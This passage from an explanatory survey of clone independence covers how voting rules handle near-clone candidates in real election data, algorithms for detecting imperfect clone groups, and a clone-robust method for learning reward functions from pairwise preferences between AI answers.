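The skating contests aren't useful for comparing the rules, because they usually have a clear winner who would still win if any other candidate withdrew. In the other two collections, instant runoff and ranked pairs do better than Borda and plurality. In the Scottish elections, instant runoff and ranked pairs fail for 6% of close pairs, compared with 16% for Borda and plurality.

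Some of this advantage arises because a rule that is less sensitive to any loser's withdrawal, clone or not, will also do better on close pairs. Under ranked pairs, 98% of the Scottish elections would have had the same result whichever loser withdrew, compared with 93% under instant runoff, 84% under Borda and 68% under plurality.

Plurality satisfies the weaker version 96% of the time over all Scottish pairs, but only 87% of the time for close pairs. Borda falls from 98% to 92%, while instant runoff and ranked pairs rise from 99% to 100%. So plurality and Borda fail more often on the pairs one would expect to split votes, but instant runoff and ranked pairs, which are independent of perfect clones, do not. This supports the idea that Tideman's criterion is relevant to near-clones, even though the theorems don't guarantee it.

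The weaker version is less useful for comparing pairs at different distances. In the deliberation data, instant runoff violates it for 5% of the pairs that two of the five voters separated, but for only 3% of the pairs that all five separated. Candidates who are far apart on every ballot are often a favourite and an obvious loser, and removing the loser does not change the result. Delemazure concludes that the weaker version may be too weak to mean much in practice. The rules satisfy the stricter version more often as α falls, as one would hope.

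The Scottish comparison is also limited because Delemazure applied single-winner rules to ballots from elections with several seats. In a single-seat race under plurality, parties would probably nominate fewer candidates, and voters might rank them differently.

### Detecting imperfect clones

For pairs of candidates, α and β are easy to compute by checking every pair. Larger groups are harder, since twenty candidates form more than a million groups. In *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024) look for the group of a given size that the most voters rank together. Their method lists every group of that many consecutive candidates on any ballot, then counts how many voters rank each group together. This takes polynomial time, and only seconds for a few hundred voters and candidates.

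They illustrate the idea with six voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, f, e, d |
| 2 | c, b, a, d, e, f |
| 3 | a, f, e, b, c, d |
| 4 | d, e, f, c, b, a |
| 5 | a, c, b, d, e, f |
| 6 | f, e, a, b, c, d |

All six voters rank e and f consecutively. All but voter 3 also rank a, b and c consecutively, so those three would be a clone set if voter 3 were removed.

Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, compare this with another kind of imperfection, in which every voter must keep the group roughly together but may rank up to q outsiders among its members. Deciding whether such a group of a given size exists is NP-complete. The difficulty is that the group may not form a run on any ballot. An example from Janeczko and colleagues has three voters, who rank nine candidates as follows:

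- a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, i
- d, f, g, i, a, b, c, h, e
- a, b, c, f, e, i, d, h, g

Each voter ranks exactly one outsider between members of the group a, b, c and e, but the outsider is different for each voter. A search through runs of four consecutive candidates would never find this group.

If q is small, Faliszewski and colleagues can still find such groups quickly. They pick one ballot and guess the group's highest and lowest members there, which leaves at most q outsiders to remove from the candidates in between. If another voter spreads the remaining candidates too widely, either the highest or the lowest of them on that ballot must be an outsider, so the method tries removing each. With at most q removals and two options for each, there are no more than 2^q combinations per starting guess, or eight when q = 3.

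Dividing all the candidates into imperfect clone groups is harder still. Under either definition, this is easy if groups are limited to two members but NP-complete if they may have three. If the same voters must recognise every group, it is NP-complete even with a limit of two. For practical use, Faliszewski and colleagues recommend heuristic methods such as integer programming software.

### Learning from preferences between AI answers

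AI developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. An algorithm uses these choices to learn a reward function, which scores each answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that adding an answer very similar to an existing one should change the scores only slightly. They measure similarity by the content of the answers, so they don't have to infer it from people's rankings.

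The standard method, regularised maximum likelihood, fails this test. Like Borda, it orders answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data. In one example, a beats b in 64% of comparisons, a beats c in 45%, and b beats c in 64%. Answer a ranks first, but adding a copy of c moves b ahead of it.

Procaccia and colleagues' alternative method weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-duplicates split one weight. They prove that the method passes the test for near-clones if each person values similar answers similarly, the data include a comparison of every pair, and the win rates match those of the whole population. In practice, however, an answer often appears in only one comparison.

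They also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris, using a language model instead of human judges. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method but barely affected the weighted scores. They built this case to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often duplicates distort real training.
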